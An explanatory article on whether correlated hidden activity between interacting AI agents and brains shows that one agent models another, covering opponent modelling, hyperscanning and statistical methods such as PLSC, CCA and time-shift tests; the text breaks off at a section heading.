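# Can shared activity between AI agents show that they model each other?

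## What it means for one agent to model another

An artificial agent is a program that receives observations of its surroundings and chooses actions. When two agents interact, researchers can record the internal activity of both and look for patterns that rise and fall together. They have reported such patterns between human brains, between animal brains and, more recently, between artificial agents. Researchers disagree about what these patterns mean. Shared activity might show that each agent has a model of the other, meaning an internal estimate of the other's goals or future actions. It might also arise because both agents receive the same information, or because their actions are synchronized.

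Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, trained pairs of agents, a chaser and an explorer, in a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. The chaser earned reward by colliding with the explorer. The explorer earned reward by visiting new tiles, and it learned to keep its distance from the chaser. Each agent could move up, down, left or right. At every step, its neural network received its own position and the other agent's position, but the second input was blank if the other agent was outside its 7-by-7-tile field of vision. The researchers recorded the activity of both networks during play. What in those recordings would show that the chaser has a model of the explorer?

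Each network has 256 units, and each unit holds one number that changes from step to step. An agent's hidden activity is the full set of these numbers at a given moment, which corresponds to the hidden states of a language model. The chaser's hidden activity is then a point that moves through a space with 256 axes, one for each unit. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units, such as 0.8 times the activity of unit 12 minus 0.6 times the activity of unit 40. Computing this combination at every step gives a single curve over time. A subspace is a set of such directions. The shared subspace of two agents consists of the directions in their activity that vary together more than chance predicts, and each agent's unique subspace consists of the directions that remain.

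Zhang, Phi and colleagues found shared directions between chasers and explorers. But activity in the two networks might rise together because both track the distance between the agents, which each network can compute from its own inputs whenever the other agent is in view. The match would be real, but it would not show whether the chaser has any estimate of the explorer's aims.

### What an agent can model about another

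Computer scientists were building agents that model other agents long before anyone compared the agents' hidden activity. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) define a model as a function m that takes some part of the observed interaction history H = (o¹, …, oᵗ) and returns m(H), an estimate of some property of the other agent. When the two agents compete, this is usually called opponent modelling, a term that goes back to early work on chess and similar games. The predicted properties vary a good deal, and most of the examples below come from Albrecht and Stone's survey.

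| Property | What the model returns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The probability of each action in a given situation | A player expects the other to repeat its past actions at their past frequencies |
| Type | The relative likelihood of several known ways of behaving | A chaser weighs up whether an explorer is bold or timid |
| Play style | A label | A program classes a video-game player as "aggressive" or "defensive" |
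| Goal and plan | The intended result and the steps towards it | A security system infers what an intruder is trying to reach |
| Belief | What the other agent takes to be true, including about the modeller | "I think that you think that I think…" |
| Preferences | A function that scores outcomes as the other agent would | A program works backwards from a player's moves to the outcomes it values |
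| Skill | How well or how far ahead the other agent plans | A model of a checkers player includes the depth of its search |

Reasoning about types is the easiest case to work through. Suppose the chaser may be facing either of two explorers. A bold explorer heads for the nearest new tile even when the chaser stands beside it, with probability 0.8. A timid one does so with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs. Before the first move the chaser assigns each type a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule revises these figures after every action:

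P(type | H) ∝ P(type) × P(a¹ | type) × … × P(aᵗ | type)

After two bold moves, the probability that the explorer is bold is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 0.94. This estimate of what kind of agent the explorer is comes from its past moves and appears nowhere on the grid. The chaser can use it by going to the next new tile and waiting there instead of following. The estimate can also be badly wrong. Albrecht and Stone point out that Bayesian probabilities of this kind are relative, so a figure close to 1 means only that one candidate fits better than the others on the list.

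*Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) gives a precise sense in which a property can be hidden. The full state of the problem consists of the environment's state and the other agent's strategy, and the modelling agent observes only the first. It has to maintain a probability distribution over candidate strategies and revise it as it observes the other agent's actions. By this standard, the explorer's position is visible whenever the explorer is in view, but its goal is never visible. Its position after it leaves the field of vision is a borderline case. It belongs with the visible properties, because a program makes the same sort of estimate when it tracks a ball rolling behind a screen, and a ball has no goal or policy.

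To model another agent, an agent must also use its estimate of the other to decide how to act. In the account of opponent modelling in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), the estimate of the opponent's policy is a direct input to the agent's choice of action. The paper identifies two difficulties. The opponent's policy keeps changing while the agent gathers data on it, and if both agents model each other, each must estimate what the other estimates about it, with no natural place to stop.

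Given those drawbacks, skilled play is weak evidence that an agent has a model. Albrecht and Stone note that agents can learn to coordinate without constructing models of each other. Researchers are still investigating whether modelling is worthwhile. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) describes agents that infer where an opponent intends to go from partial observations, and examines when this helps.

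Most of the agents in the survey keep their model in a separate component that an engineer can inspect. The chaser has no such component. Albrecht and Stone call modelling implicit when aspects of the other agent are built into some other structure or process, and they observe that explicit models are easier to inspect. Implicit modelling also makes it less clear what counts as a model. Suppose a chaser trains against only one explorer. Its weights, the connection strengths that stay fixed after training, may come to suit that explorer's habits so well that the chaser cuts corners exactly where the explorer tends to turn. But its hidden activity need not represent the explorer's policy, because that policy never varied and the chaser had nothing to estimate during play. A recording of hidden activity can reveal partner modelling only if an agent forms its estimate during the interaction and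 would form a different one with a different partner.

Psychologists faced a related problem with chimpanzees. Suppose a subordinate chimpanzee changes its behaviour according to what a dominant one does. *Snipping or Editing?* describes two possible explanations from the philosopher Elliott Sober, each a chain of causes. In the first, the dominant's behaviour leads the subordinate to form beliefs about that behaviour, then beliefs about the dominant's mind, which produce its response. The second omits the beliefs about the mind. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk called the difficulty of telling the two apart the logical problem. Both chains start from the same observations, so a rule that links observed behaviour directly to a response can produce the same response as an inference about the dominant's mind.

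The problem is easier with artificial agents, though it remains. Researchers can search inside the network for the intermediate step. They have reason to believe it exists if a single internal estimate draws on many different observations and affects many different responses, including responses to situations the agent never met in training.

### Four claims of rising strength

Four different claims about a pair of agents are easy to run together. Each asserts more than the one before it about what goes on inside the agents:

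1. The agents receive common input: something reaches both of them and drives their activity, such as a scene, a text or a task schedule.
2. The agents show coordinated behaviour: their actions correlate in time, whether or not they are the same actions.
3. One agent's activity shows partner encoding: it carries information about what the other visibly does or where it is.
4. One agent engages in partner modelling: it has an internal estimate of the other's hidden properties, such as its goal, policy, beliefs or skill, and uses that estimate to predict the other or respond to it.

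Two agents that have never met can show matching activity because they receive the same input. *Collaborative rule learning promotes interbrain information alignment* (2025) compared real pairs, who had worked together, with pseudo-pairs, made by combining the recordings of two people who had not. Brain activity aligned in both kinds of pair between 45 and 180 milliseconds after a stimulus appeared, but after 200 milliseconds there was alignment specific to the real pairs.

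Coordinated behaviour also produces matching activity. Each network's activity drives its own agent's movements, so if the chaser turns left whenever the explorer does, the activity behind those turns will correlate too. Coordinated movements can also differ, as when one mouse attacks and the other defends itself.

To test for partner encoding in mice, Zhang, Phi and colleagues separated the partner's movements that correlated with the subject's own from those that did not. Activity that follows the uncorrelated movements cannot be a by-product of the subject's own behaviour, so it must carry information about the partner. Partner encoding is less surprising in the grid world, because the chaser receives the explorer's position as an input and its activity should carry some trace of that position. The researchers could also tell from an agent's activity whether its partner was approaching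 or escaping. But they defined an escape as a move that increases the explorer's distance from the chaser's last position, and a network can register that increase without estimating why the explorer moved.

Partner modelling requires more, and work on representation helps to specify how much. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) distinguishes four things a study may show about a neural response: that it is sensitive to a feature of the world, specific to that feature, invariant to other features, and functional, meaning that other processes can use the information. If a direction in the chaser's activity represents the explorer's goal, it should change when the goal changes and seldom otherwise. For a given goal, it should be the same wherever the explorer is, and the chaser's moves should depend on it.

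Researchers most easily skip the requirement that the chaser's moves depend on the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes information that an observer can decode from a system from information that the system uses in later computations. In human vision, the paper notes, observers can decode an object's category from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. Researchers usually test whether a system uses information by removing or altering it and checking whether behaviour changes as expected. *Use and usability* (2026) takes a stricter view, that information available to a hypothetical decoder may not count as a representation at all if no other part of the system can access it.

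Philosophers disagree about what else to require. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria from Harding (2023), but leaves the third off its own list: the activity bears information about a property, the system uses that information for a task, and the system can misrepresent the property. Whether or not a definition requires misrepresentation, errors can be useful evidence that an agent models its partner. For example, if the chaser wrongly takes a timid explorer for a bold one and waits at a tile that the explorer then avoids, the mistake is hard to explain from the visible positions alone.

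### Why researchers record both agents

A model of the explorer would be inside the chaser, but researchers record both agents. This practice comes from neuroscience, where it is called hyperscanning and involves measuring two or more people's brains at the same time while they interact. Scholkmann, Holper and colleagues (2013), in *A new methodical approach in neuroscience*, date the first such recording with functional magnetic resonance imaging to about ten years earlier, and argue that recordings of single people cannot capture the mechanisms at work in real interaction. *The brain timewise* puts the criticism more sharply, calling ordinary brain imaging "spectator science" in which people lie still and react to prepared stimuli. Its best example is conversation, where the gap between speakers is typically a few hundred milliseconds or less. That is too short for a listener to wait for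 the other person to finish before preparing a reply, so people must be predicting when the turn will end.

Konvalinka and Roepstorff (2012), in *The two-brain approach*, found that few studies had used the method, and attributed this to the difficulty of designing experiments that were both feasible and relevant to the theory. In later hyperscanning studies, pairs of people have played economic games, made music or tapped their fingers together. Many of these studies report inter-brain synchrony, a statistical relation in time between the activity of the two brains.

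Bolotta and Dumas (2022), in *Social Neuro AI*, made the same complaint about artificial intelligence research, most of which, in their view, treats intelligence as the product of a solitary agent exploring the world. Zhang, Phi and colleagues then applied the method to AI as well, reasoning that the participants in an interaction form a single system and that a study of one brain may miss what arises between them. UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* draws a strong conclusion from the results and quotes Weizhe Hong, who led the work, on the prospect of "AI that can truly understand and engage in social interactions". Such understanding would seem to require partner modelling, but the partner behaviours that the team decoded from its agents, approach and escape, are visible.

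The same gap exists with language models. In *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) start from the hypothesis that a model in conversation reasons about its partner's emotions and intentions. If so, they argue, its hidden states should help to predict the partner's. That seems fair, but two models that read the same dialogue may have mutually predictable hidden states even if neither reasons about the other, so the study needs control conditions.

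An agent can also model its partner without any shared activity between them. If the chaser forms an estimate of the explorer's skill early in the game and then keeps it fixed, the estimate cannot vary with anything in the explorer from then on. Because a model belongs to one agent and shared activity to the pair, finding either does not establish the other.

The distinction matters in practice to people who inspect systems made of several agents. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that explaining one component's choice at one moment cannot account for the failure of a long sequence of steps, and calls for methods that trace causes through a whole system. Measures of shared activity cover two agents at once, but an inspector who measures only that overlap would not learn, for example, why two agents never work on the same file. If a common schedule keeps them apart, changing the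 schedule will end the pattern. If each agent anticipates the other, the pattern may well survive the change, and either agent may adapt to a replacement partner in ways that nobody planned.

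## How a shared subspace is computed and tested

Suppose a researcher has recorded a chaser and an explorer over T time steps. The recordings form two tables, X for the chaser and Y for the explorer, with one column per unit and one row per time step, so the same row in each table comes from the same moment of the game. The researcher wants to find directions in X and directions in Y whose activity varies together. Zhang, Phi and colleagues did this with partial least squares correlation (PLSC), which finds the pairs of directions with the greatest covariance. Covariance depends on how closely two quantities follow each other and on how widely each varies.

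### Partial least squares correlation, step by step

The calculation begins by z-scoring each unit, which means subtracting the unit's average over the recording and dividing by its standard deviation. Every unit then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so no unit dominates merely because its numbers are large. The next step forms the cross-covariance matrix:

C = XᵀY / (T − 1)

The entry in row i and column j is the covariance between the chaser's unit i and the explorer's unit j. For two networks of 256 units, C has 65,536 entries. A singular value decomposition then splits this matrix into simpler parts:

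C = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U are directions in the chaser's activity, and the columns of V are directions in the explorer's. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, largest first. Each singular value is the covariance between the chaser's activity along one column of U and the explorer's activity along the matching column of V. The first pair of columns has the greatest covariance possible for directions of length 1, and each later pair has the greatest covariance possible among such directions at right angles to the earlier ones. *Evaluating permutation-based inference for partial least squares analysis of neuroimaging data* (Danyluik, Zeighami and colleagues, 2025) describes the same steps for brain imaging, where researchers typically use PLSC to relate brain measures to behaviour.

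The researcher projects each agent's activity onto that agent's direction in pair i. This gives two time series, Xuᵢ and Yvᵢ, and their correlation shows how closely the agents match on dimension i.

An example with two units per agent shows how the decomposition works. Suppose the cross-covariance matrix is

C = [[0.4, 0.2], [0.2, 0.1]]

The chaser's first unit has a covariance of 0.4 with the explorer's first unit and 0.2 with its second. The chaser's second unit has covariances of 0.2 and 0.1. The second row is exactly half the first, so a single pattern accounts for the whole matrix:

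C = 0.5 × uuᵀ, where u = (2, 1)/√5

Multiplying this out gives 0.5 × 4/5 = 0.4 for the first entry, 0.5 × 2/5 = 0.2 for the next two and 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.1 for the last. The only non-zero singular value is therefore 0.5, and its direction is (2, 1)/√5 in both agents. To follow the chaser's shared activity, the researcher adds 0.89 times the activity of its first unit to 0.45 times the activity of its second at every step.

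The direction at right angles to this one, (1, −2)/√5, has no covariance with anything in the explorer, so it forms the chaser's unique subspace. In real recordings, noise makes practically every singular value greater than zero, so the researcher needs a test to decide which dimensions to keep. Zhang, Phi and colleagues removed the dimensions that passed their test, then used principal component analysis to find the directions of greatest variance in the remainder of a single agent's activity. If the columns of P are the chaser's shared directions, the remainder is X(I − PPᵀ). "Unique" therefore means only that activity did not pass the test for sharing, and a shared signal too weak to pass will end up in the unique subspace.

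### Covariance or correlation

A singular value of 0.5 does not measure how closely the two agents match. If the two units within each agent are uncorrelated, the activity along u has a variance of 1, and the correlation between the agents is also 0.5. If the units within each agent instead correlate at 0.5, the variance along u rises to 1.4 and the correlation between the agents drops to 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36, even though C is the same.

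Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for the greatest correlation instead. With C_X and C_Y as the covariance matrices within each agent, the two methods maximise different quantities:

PLSC: uᵀCv, with u and v of length 1

CCA: uᵀCv / √(uᵀC_X u × vᵀC_Y v)

In the version of the example with correlated units, CCA puts all its weight on the first unit of each agent and reaches a correlation of 0.4. PLSC also includes the second unit of each agent, which covaries with the partner only because it is correlated with the first unit.

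PLSC and CCA can also rank signals in opposite orders. Suppose one signal has a variance of 9 in both agents and a correlation of 0.2 between them, which gives a covariance of 0.2 × 3 × 3 = 1.8. Another has a variance of 1 in both agents and a correlation of 0.9, so its covariance is 0.9. PLSC ranks the first signal higher because it uses covariance, while CCA ranks the second higher because it uses correlation. Z-scoring each unit does not remove such differences in variance, because nine perfectly correlated units still have a joint direction with a variance of 9.

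Zhang, Phi and colleagues chose PLSC for neural activity because CCA can pick out a well-correlated signal that makes up only a small fraction of the total activity, which makes it more susceptible to noise. They repeated the analysis with CCA and reached similar conclusions. For the behaviour of their mice they preferred CCA, because the 75 features of posture and movement they had defined partly overlapped, which could have inflated the covariance.

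These reasons for using PLSC are good if the aim is to describe what two brains have in common, but weaker if the aim is to find a partner model. A chaser's estimate of the explorer's boldness may account for little of the chaser's activity, and PLSC could then rank it far below a large signal that is only loosely matched between the agents, such as the distance between them.

### Predicting one agent from the other, and comparing the two on the same inputs

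PLSC and CCA treat the two agents alike, but modelling can be one-sided. Reduced-rank regression has a direction built in. It predicts the explorer's activity from the chaser's:

Y ≈ XB, where B has rank at most r

Ordinary regression would fit a separate set of weights for each of the explorer's units. The limit on rank makes every prediction depend on the same r directions in the chaser's activity. Zhang, Phi and colleagues rejected the method because it is asymmetric and they wanted to know what the pair shared. The asymmetry could be useful for testing whether the chaser models the explorer, although a good prediction would still not show which agent had influenced the other.

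Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used ridge regression to predict one language model's hidden states from another's. At each turn of a conversation they recorded the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, a token being a word or piece of a word. They then fitted weights W and a constant b for every pairing of a layer in one model with a layer in the other, choosing the values that minimise

‖Y − XW − 1b‖² + λ‖W‖²

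The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large weights, with λ set to 0.1, and makes the fit less sensitive to noise. The score is R², the share of the variance in Y that the predictions account for. It falls below zero when the predictions are worse than guessing the average. Ridge regression does not give a subspace, since all the units in X can contribute to the prediction. The researchers combined the R² scores across layers into a measure called SyncR².

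Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gives a single score from 0 to 1. In its linear form, for tables whose columns have a mean of zero, the score is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the two-unit example with uncorrelated units, this gives 0.25/2, or 0.125. The numerator is proportional to the sum of the squared singular values of C, so CKA combines into one number what PLSC separates into dimensions.

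In practice, CKA differs in what each row represents. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, gave the same fixed texts to each of 23 language models, including 1,000 passages from WikiText, a collection of general prose. For each pair of models, a row held both models' hidden activity after the same text. The models did not interact during this calculation. The score also depends on the texts. The pairs of models ranked somewhat differently on WikiText than on a set of school mathematics problems.

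All five methods can run on any two tables with paired rows. CKA scores how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs, so its score is meaningless if the inputs differ. The other four require only that paired rows come from the same moment or turn, and the agents may see quite different things.

| Method | What it returns | Treats both agents alike | Needs matched inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLSC | Pairs of directions with the greatest covariance | Yes | No |
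| CCA | Pairs of directions with the greatest correlation | Yes | Only when used to compare networks on fixed inputs |
| Reduced-rank regression | A few directions in one agent that best predict the other | No | No |
| Ridge regression | Weights on all of one agent's units that predict the other | No | No |
| CKA | One score for how similarly two networks arrange a set of inputs | Yes | Yes |

Neuroscientists make the same distinction. In *Quantification of inter-brain coupling*, Hakim, De Felice and colleagues (2023) counted 27 methods in 215 hyperscanning studies, which record people's brains simultaneously. They contrast these studies with experiments that scan people on different days as they watch the same film. The separate scans can show that two brains respond alike to the film, but not how people adapt to each other.

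### The time-shift test

PLSC finds directions with positive covariance in almost any two recordings, even unrelated ones. Zhang, Phi and colleagues therefore compared each dimension with a null distribution. To build it, they shifted one agent's activity in time relative to the other's by 10,000 random lags and recomputed the singular values and correlations for each lag. Shifting preserves each agent's own activity but disrupts the alignment between the two, including any alignment caused by input that drives both agents. A dimension that passes this test may therefore still reflect common input.

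A dimension counted as shared only if both its singular value and its correlation exceeded the 97.5th percentile of their null distributions, so each had to exceed about 9,750 of the 10,000 values from shifted data. Requiring both makes sense because a dimension with very large variance can have a high singular value despite a weak correlation, while one with tiny variance can be highly correlated but hardly matter to either network.

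The researchers also counted shared dimensions from the top and stopped at the first one that failed. If dimensions 1, 2, 3 and 5 passed and dimension 4 failed, the pair had three shared dimensions. This rule limits false alarms because two unrelated agents can appear to share something only if the top dimension passes. With a valid null distribution, that happens at most 2.5 per cent of the time, however many other dimensions the researchers examine.

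Small changes to the null distribution can make a test of this kind unreliable. Standard PLSC software for brain imaging rotates the directions from each shuffled dataset to align with the original ones before comparing the two sets. Danyluik and colleagues tried this on pure noise, with 100 datasets at each of ten sample sizes between 10 and 10,000. With the rotation, the top dimension was significant nearly every time, except in small samples when they rotated only the side with fewer variables. It was seldom significant without the rotation. Rotating spreads covariance across the dimensions, which lowers the null values used to test the top dimension.

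The procedure that Zhang, Phi and colleagues describe includes no rotation, which is an advantage. But when Danyluik and colleagues applied the unrotated test to samples of up to 20,000 people from the UK Biobank, a large health database, every dimension tended to become significant as the sample grew. The number of significant dimensions may therefore be a poor measure of how much activity two agents share when the recording is long enough.

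### Activity that drifts

Successive time steps are not independent, because an agent in the grid moves at most one tile per step and its recurrent network feeds its own previous activity back in. Its activity is therefore autocorrelated, meaning that the value at one step resembles the value at the step before. Two signals that both change slowly can look closely related by accident. The statistician Udny Yule called such accidental relationships "nonsense correlations" in 1926, and illustrated them with mortality rates and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical case in which the activity of mouse neurons correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

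Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten neurons whose firing rates drifted slowly over 200 trials, and an unrelated behavioural variable. A standard test found a significant relation between them in all 1,000 simulations. The test assumes that the 200 trials are independent observations, but a signal that drifts upward once during a session provides little more than one independent observation.

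PLSC increases the danger because it can pick out, from hundreds of units in each agent, those whose drifts happen to agree. Accidental correlations between the average activity of two brains should be negative about as often as positive, so a consistently positive sign across many pairs is evidence of a real relation. PLSC removes this check because it always orients its directions so that their covariance is positive.

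Time shifts help because a shifted signal drifts as slowly as the original, but they do not solve the problem completely. Researchers usually make the shift circular, moving the part that falls off the end of the recording to the beginning, and Zhang, Phi and colleagues describe circular shifts for several of their tests. If the signal ends at a different level from where it began, the wrap creates a sudden jump. The shifted signal then matches the partner worse than an unrelated but smooth signal would, which makes the real data look better than they should. In Harris's simulations, circular shifting produced many more false positives than shifting without the wrap. The 10,000 lags also provide far fewer than 10,000 independent comparisons, because a slow signal shifted by 40 steps is almost the same as one shifted by 41.

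There is some disagreement about how much this matters. In the simulations in *Insights in neuronal tuning*, a modified circular shift found the most real relations without exceeding the expected rate of false positives. One of the paper's reviewers at the journal *eLife* objected that readers might wrongly conclude that circular shifting is always safe. The paper didn't prove that its modifications work or analyse when they fail.

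A safer version exists. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, takes a central stretch of one recording and compares it with stretches of the other that start up to N steps earlier or later, with no wrapping. Let m be the number of shifts, including no shift at all, that give an association at least as strong as the unshifted one. If the two series are independent, then

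P(m ≤ M) ≤ M/(N + 1)

With N = 19, significance at the 5 per cent level requires m = 1, so the unshifted association must exceed all 38 shifted ones. Dividing instead by 39, the number of values compared, can double the rate of false positives. In the proof for M = 1, a step is a peak if its value is higher than every other value within N steps of it. Two peaks cannot lie within N steps of each other, so any run of N + 1 steps contains at most one. If every step is equally likely to be a peak, that chance is at most 1/(N + 1).

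The proof assumes that the shifted series is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties do not change over the session. An agent that begins every episode with all the tiles unexplored and ends it with few left may violate this assumption. The test also discards data at both ends of the recording. In the simulations of drifting neurons, the test gave false positives less than 3 per cent of the time and detected 89 to 100 per cent of the real relations.

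Zhang, Phi and colleagues ran two more checks on the average activity of their mice, one of which was phase randomisation. A Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves. The researchers kept the size of each wave, randomised its starting point and added the waves together again. The new signal should be as autocorrelated as the old one, but with its ups and downs at different times. The correlation between the mice disappeared in the randomised signals, and the researchers concluded that autocorrelation had not caused it. However, Harris found that this procedure also produces too many false positives. It makes the end of the new signal meet its beginning, and turns the mismatch between the original's two ends into fast fluctuations throughout. The randomised signal is then rougher than the original, which makes it easier for the real correlation to exceed the randomised one.

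The other check was pre-whitening, which removes autocorrelation before the comparison. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a model of the form

xₜ = φxₜ₋₁ + εₜ + θεₜ₋₁

and kept only the residual εₜ, the part of the activity that the neuron's own past does not predict. The mice's activity remained correlated. This is useful evidence, because pre-whitening also removes some of the real signal and so works against finding a relation. But it protects against nonsense correlations only if the model fits very accurately. In Harris's simulations, a similar model left slow trends behind and false positives remained too common. The grid agents may pose the same difficulty, since their units output zero whenever their input is negative and a linear model cannot reproduce that exactly.

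Harris's session permutation method avoids most of these assumptions. It tests whether neural activity predicts behaviour better within the same session than across different sessions. It needs at least five sessions, which can be paired in 5! = 120 ways. Applied to agents, it would compare, for example, the chaser's activity in episode 3 with the explorer's in episode 8. Any trend that every episode repeats would also appear in the null distribution, whereas a time shift would disrupt it. Repeated sessions are hard to run with animals, but simulated agents can play as many episodes as a researcher wants. Zhang, Phi and colleagues ran 25 for each pair.

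### Too few samples for the number of units

Even without autocorrelation, CCA can find a shared subspace where none exists if the networks have too many units relative to the number of recorded steps. With 256 units in each network and 200 recorded steps of pure noise, CCA would find perfectly correlated directions, because it has more weights to adjust than data points to fit.

Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, simulated datasets with a known true relation and found that small samples made the correlations too high and the directions wrong. When the true correlation was 0.3, CCA needed about 50 samples per feature, counting the features on both sides, to detect the relation reliably and keep the errors below 10 per cent. PLSC needed more. Studies relating brain measures to behaviour typically had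 about five samples per feature. Across 100 published CCA results, the number of samples per feature alone predicted the reported correlation with an R² of 0.83, which suggests that many of those correlations reflected the size of the study more than anything about the brain.

By this standard, two grid agents with 512 units between them would need about 25,600 independent samples. The 25 episodes of 500 steps give at most 12,500, and neighbouring steps are not independent. The comparison is rough, since a stronger relation needs fewer samples. The shortest recordings from mice are a greater concern. Zhang, Phi and colleagues report that a window of 30 to 60 seconds is enough to produce shared dimensions, though longer windows give more stable results. Mice in the smaller of their two groups had an average of 119 recorded neurons each, so at 15 frames per second such a window gives only two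 to four frames per neuron, counting both mice.

PLSC's errors can also be hard to notice because they can repeat from sample to sample. Helmer and colleagues found that in small samples, its directions lean towards the first principal component, the direction in which each dataset varies most by itself. Suppose the chaser's activity varies most with its own position on the grid. PLSC could then return roughly that direction as "shared" whatever the explorer was doing, and do so again in a new sample. CCA's directions don't have this bias, and its errors show up as results that change from sample to sample.

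This complicates a check that Danyluik and colleagues recommend, which is to split the data in half and see whether both halves give the same directions. In their simulations, agreement between the halves stayed low for pure noise and rose with the strength of a real effect. But their noise had the same variance in every direction, so it had no dominant component that could bias PLSC's directions toward it. A researcher studying agents should also measure how closely each shared direction resembles the agent's own first principal component.

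The remaining protection is to test on held-out data. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) uses the term "double dipping" for selecting something from a dataset and then analysing the selection in the same data. PLSC does this when it chooses the directions with the greatest covariance and then reports how well they correlate. Repeating the whole calculation for every time shift makes the significance test fair, but the reported correlation is still too high. The effect can be large in language models. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had 6,500 samples per pair of models and trained on 80 per cent of them. Most of their models have 4,096 units per layer. An ordinary regression with that many predictors would account for nearly 80 per cent of the variance in the 5,200 training samples even if the data were pure noise, so only a score on unseen samples is informative. Helmer and colleagues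 found that held-out scores underestimate the true correlation by about as much as scores on the training data overestimate it.

The choice of held-out data also affects the result. When Harris held out random time points from the drifting signals, the unrelated neurons appeared to predict behaviour in every simulation, because each held-out point had near neighbours in the training set. Holding out continuous blocks of trials still gave false positives in 54 per cent of simulations when the behavioural variable switched between two values, and in 92 per cent when it drifted. Training only on earlier trials and testing on later ones reduced these rates to 1 and 61 per cent.

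Harris explains that a correlation between two time series is a relation that holds, with the same weights, across repetitions of an experiment. Moments within a single session cannot establish it without further assumptions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues followed this principle by keeping each conversation entirely in the training set or the test set. The grid agents would allow the same test because their units stay the same between episodes. A researcher could find the shared directions in some episodes and apply them unchanged to others.

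## Why two agents can share activity without modelling each other

Shared directions that hold up from one episode to the next reflect a real relation between two agents, which can have several causes. Burgess (2013) uses pendulum clocks to explain these causes in *On the interpretation of synchronization in EEG hyperscanning studies*. In 1665 Christiaan Huygens described clocks on a common support whose pendulums settled into a fixed relation however he had started them. Each pendulum moved the support slightly, which nudged the other. Burgess calls this reciprocal synchrony. Synchrony is induced if an outside influence moves both clocks, and driven if one clock influences the other but not the reverse. Clocks that have no influence on each other can also stay in step for a while because they run at the same speed, which Burgess calls coincidental synchrony. Two people resting in separate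 rooms would show it if both had a dominant brain rhythm of about 10 cycles per second.

Synchrony between agents needs more categories than synchrony between clocks, because agents have goals. One agent may respond to the other's visible actions or to an estimate of the goal behind them. Burgess's scheme would class both as driven synchrony.

### Five ways to share activity

The simplest cause of shared activity is common input. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a guide to a form of brain imaging that uses light to track blood oxygen, gives the example of someone bursting into the laboratory and shouting during an experiment. Both participants' brains respond strongly and the two recordings match, although neither participant has reacted to the other.

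A shared task schedule is a common input that recurs at the same point in every session. In the grid world, for example, any activity that tracks the time since the start of an episode will change in the same way in every chaser and every explorer. Burgess showed how strong such effects can be by combining brain recordings from people tested separately into 45 pseudo-pairs. Of the 784 possible connections between two heads, 170 scored higher on a popular measure of synchrony when both people had their eyes closed than when both had them open. No information had passed between these people, but closing their eyes had changed everyone's brain rhythms in a similar way. Burgess argues that a stricter significance threshold would not solve the problem, because the similarity is real.

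Agents can also share activity because they act in coordination, since each agent's activity drives its own actions. They can coordinate even when they have little chance to model each other. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 language-model agents on a circle. At every step, each agent read a description of the others' positions relative to its own and chose to advance, stay or move back. Each also drifted at a fixed speed that the model was not given. The agents had no memory of earlier steps and no instruction to align. When GPT-5.4 mini received the positions as six summary numbers, the agents ended up almost at the same point in all 12 runs where choosing to advance moved them forward. When it received them as a histogram, the agents never aligned as closely. A Claude model showed the opposite pattern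 at the larger of two step sizes. Agents without memory cannot estimate how fast a particular neighbour drifts, so the alignment must come from how they respond to the positions described at each step.

One agent may also sense what the other is doing. Shadaydeh, Noering and colleagues (2025) set up this situation in *Directionality of Interpersonal Neural Influence in Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy Hyperscanning*. One person in each pair watched a video of a tapping hand or foot and copied the movement. The other could not see the screen and copied the first person. The researchers could identify the leader from the brain recordings alone with 62 to 71 per cent accuracy. This direction of influence does not imply modelling, because the second person had to see the movement but did not need to work out why the first was making it. A common input that reaches one agent slightly earlier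 can also look like influence.

Timing can sometimes help distinguish reaction from prediction. *Rhythms of interaction* (Hamilton, Southgate and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people take around 600 milliseconds to respond to something new, so faster coordination probably involves prediction, while slower coordination may be purely responsive. But even fast coordination may require only predicting the next movement, and a regular rhythm is enough for that.

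When one agent models its partner, a hidden property of the partner affects the activity of both. The explorer's goal affects its own activity and, through its moves, the chaser's estimate of that goal. The mutual prediction theory gives the best theoretical reason to expect such a link in people, and *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* describes it as one of the clearest accounts of inter-brain synchrony. According to the theory, each person performs actions and predicts the partner's. The brain systems for performing and predicting actions overlap, so activity in the two brains should match.

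That theory concerns predicted actions, and an agent may be able to predict its partner's actions without estimating anything particular to that partner. *A Duet for one* considers two brains that try to predict each other and concludes that they actually predict themselves. A simple form of communication emerges between them if they adopt the same generative model, which is an internal model of what causes their sensations. Two copies of one artificial network might likewise anticipate each other by computing what they would do themselves, but this method would fail with a partner that had different habits.

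Hamilton and colleagues warn that a statistical measure of coordination does not necessarily reveal the mechanism behind it. For example, an external beat and mutual adjustment can both produce a high phase-locking score.

### Why a higher correlation is not better evidence

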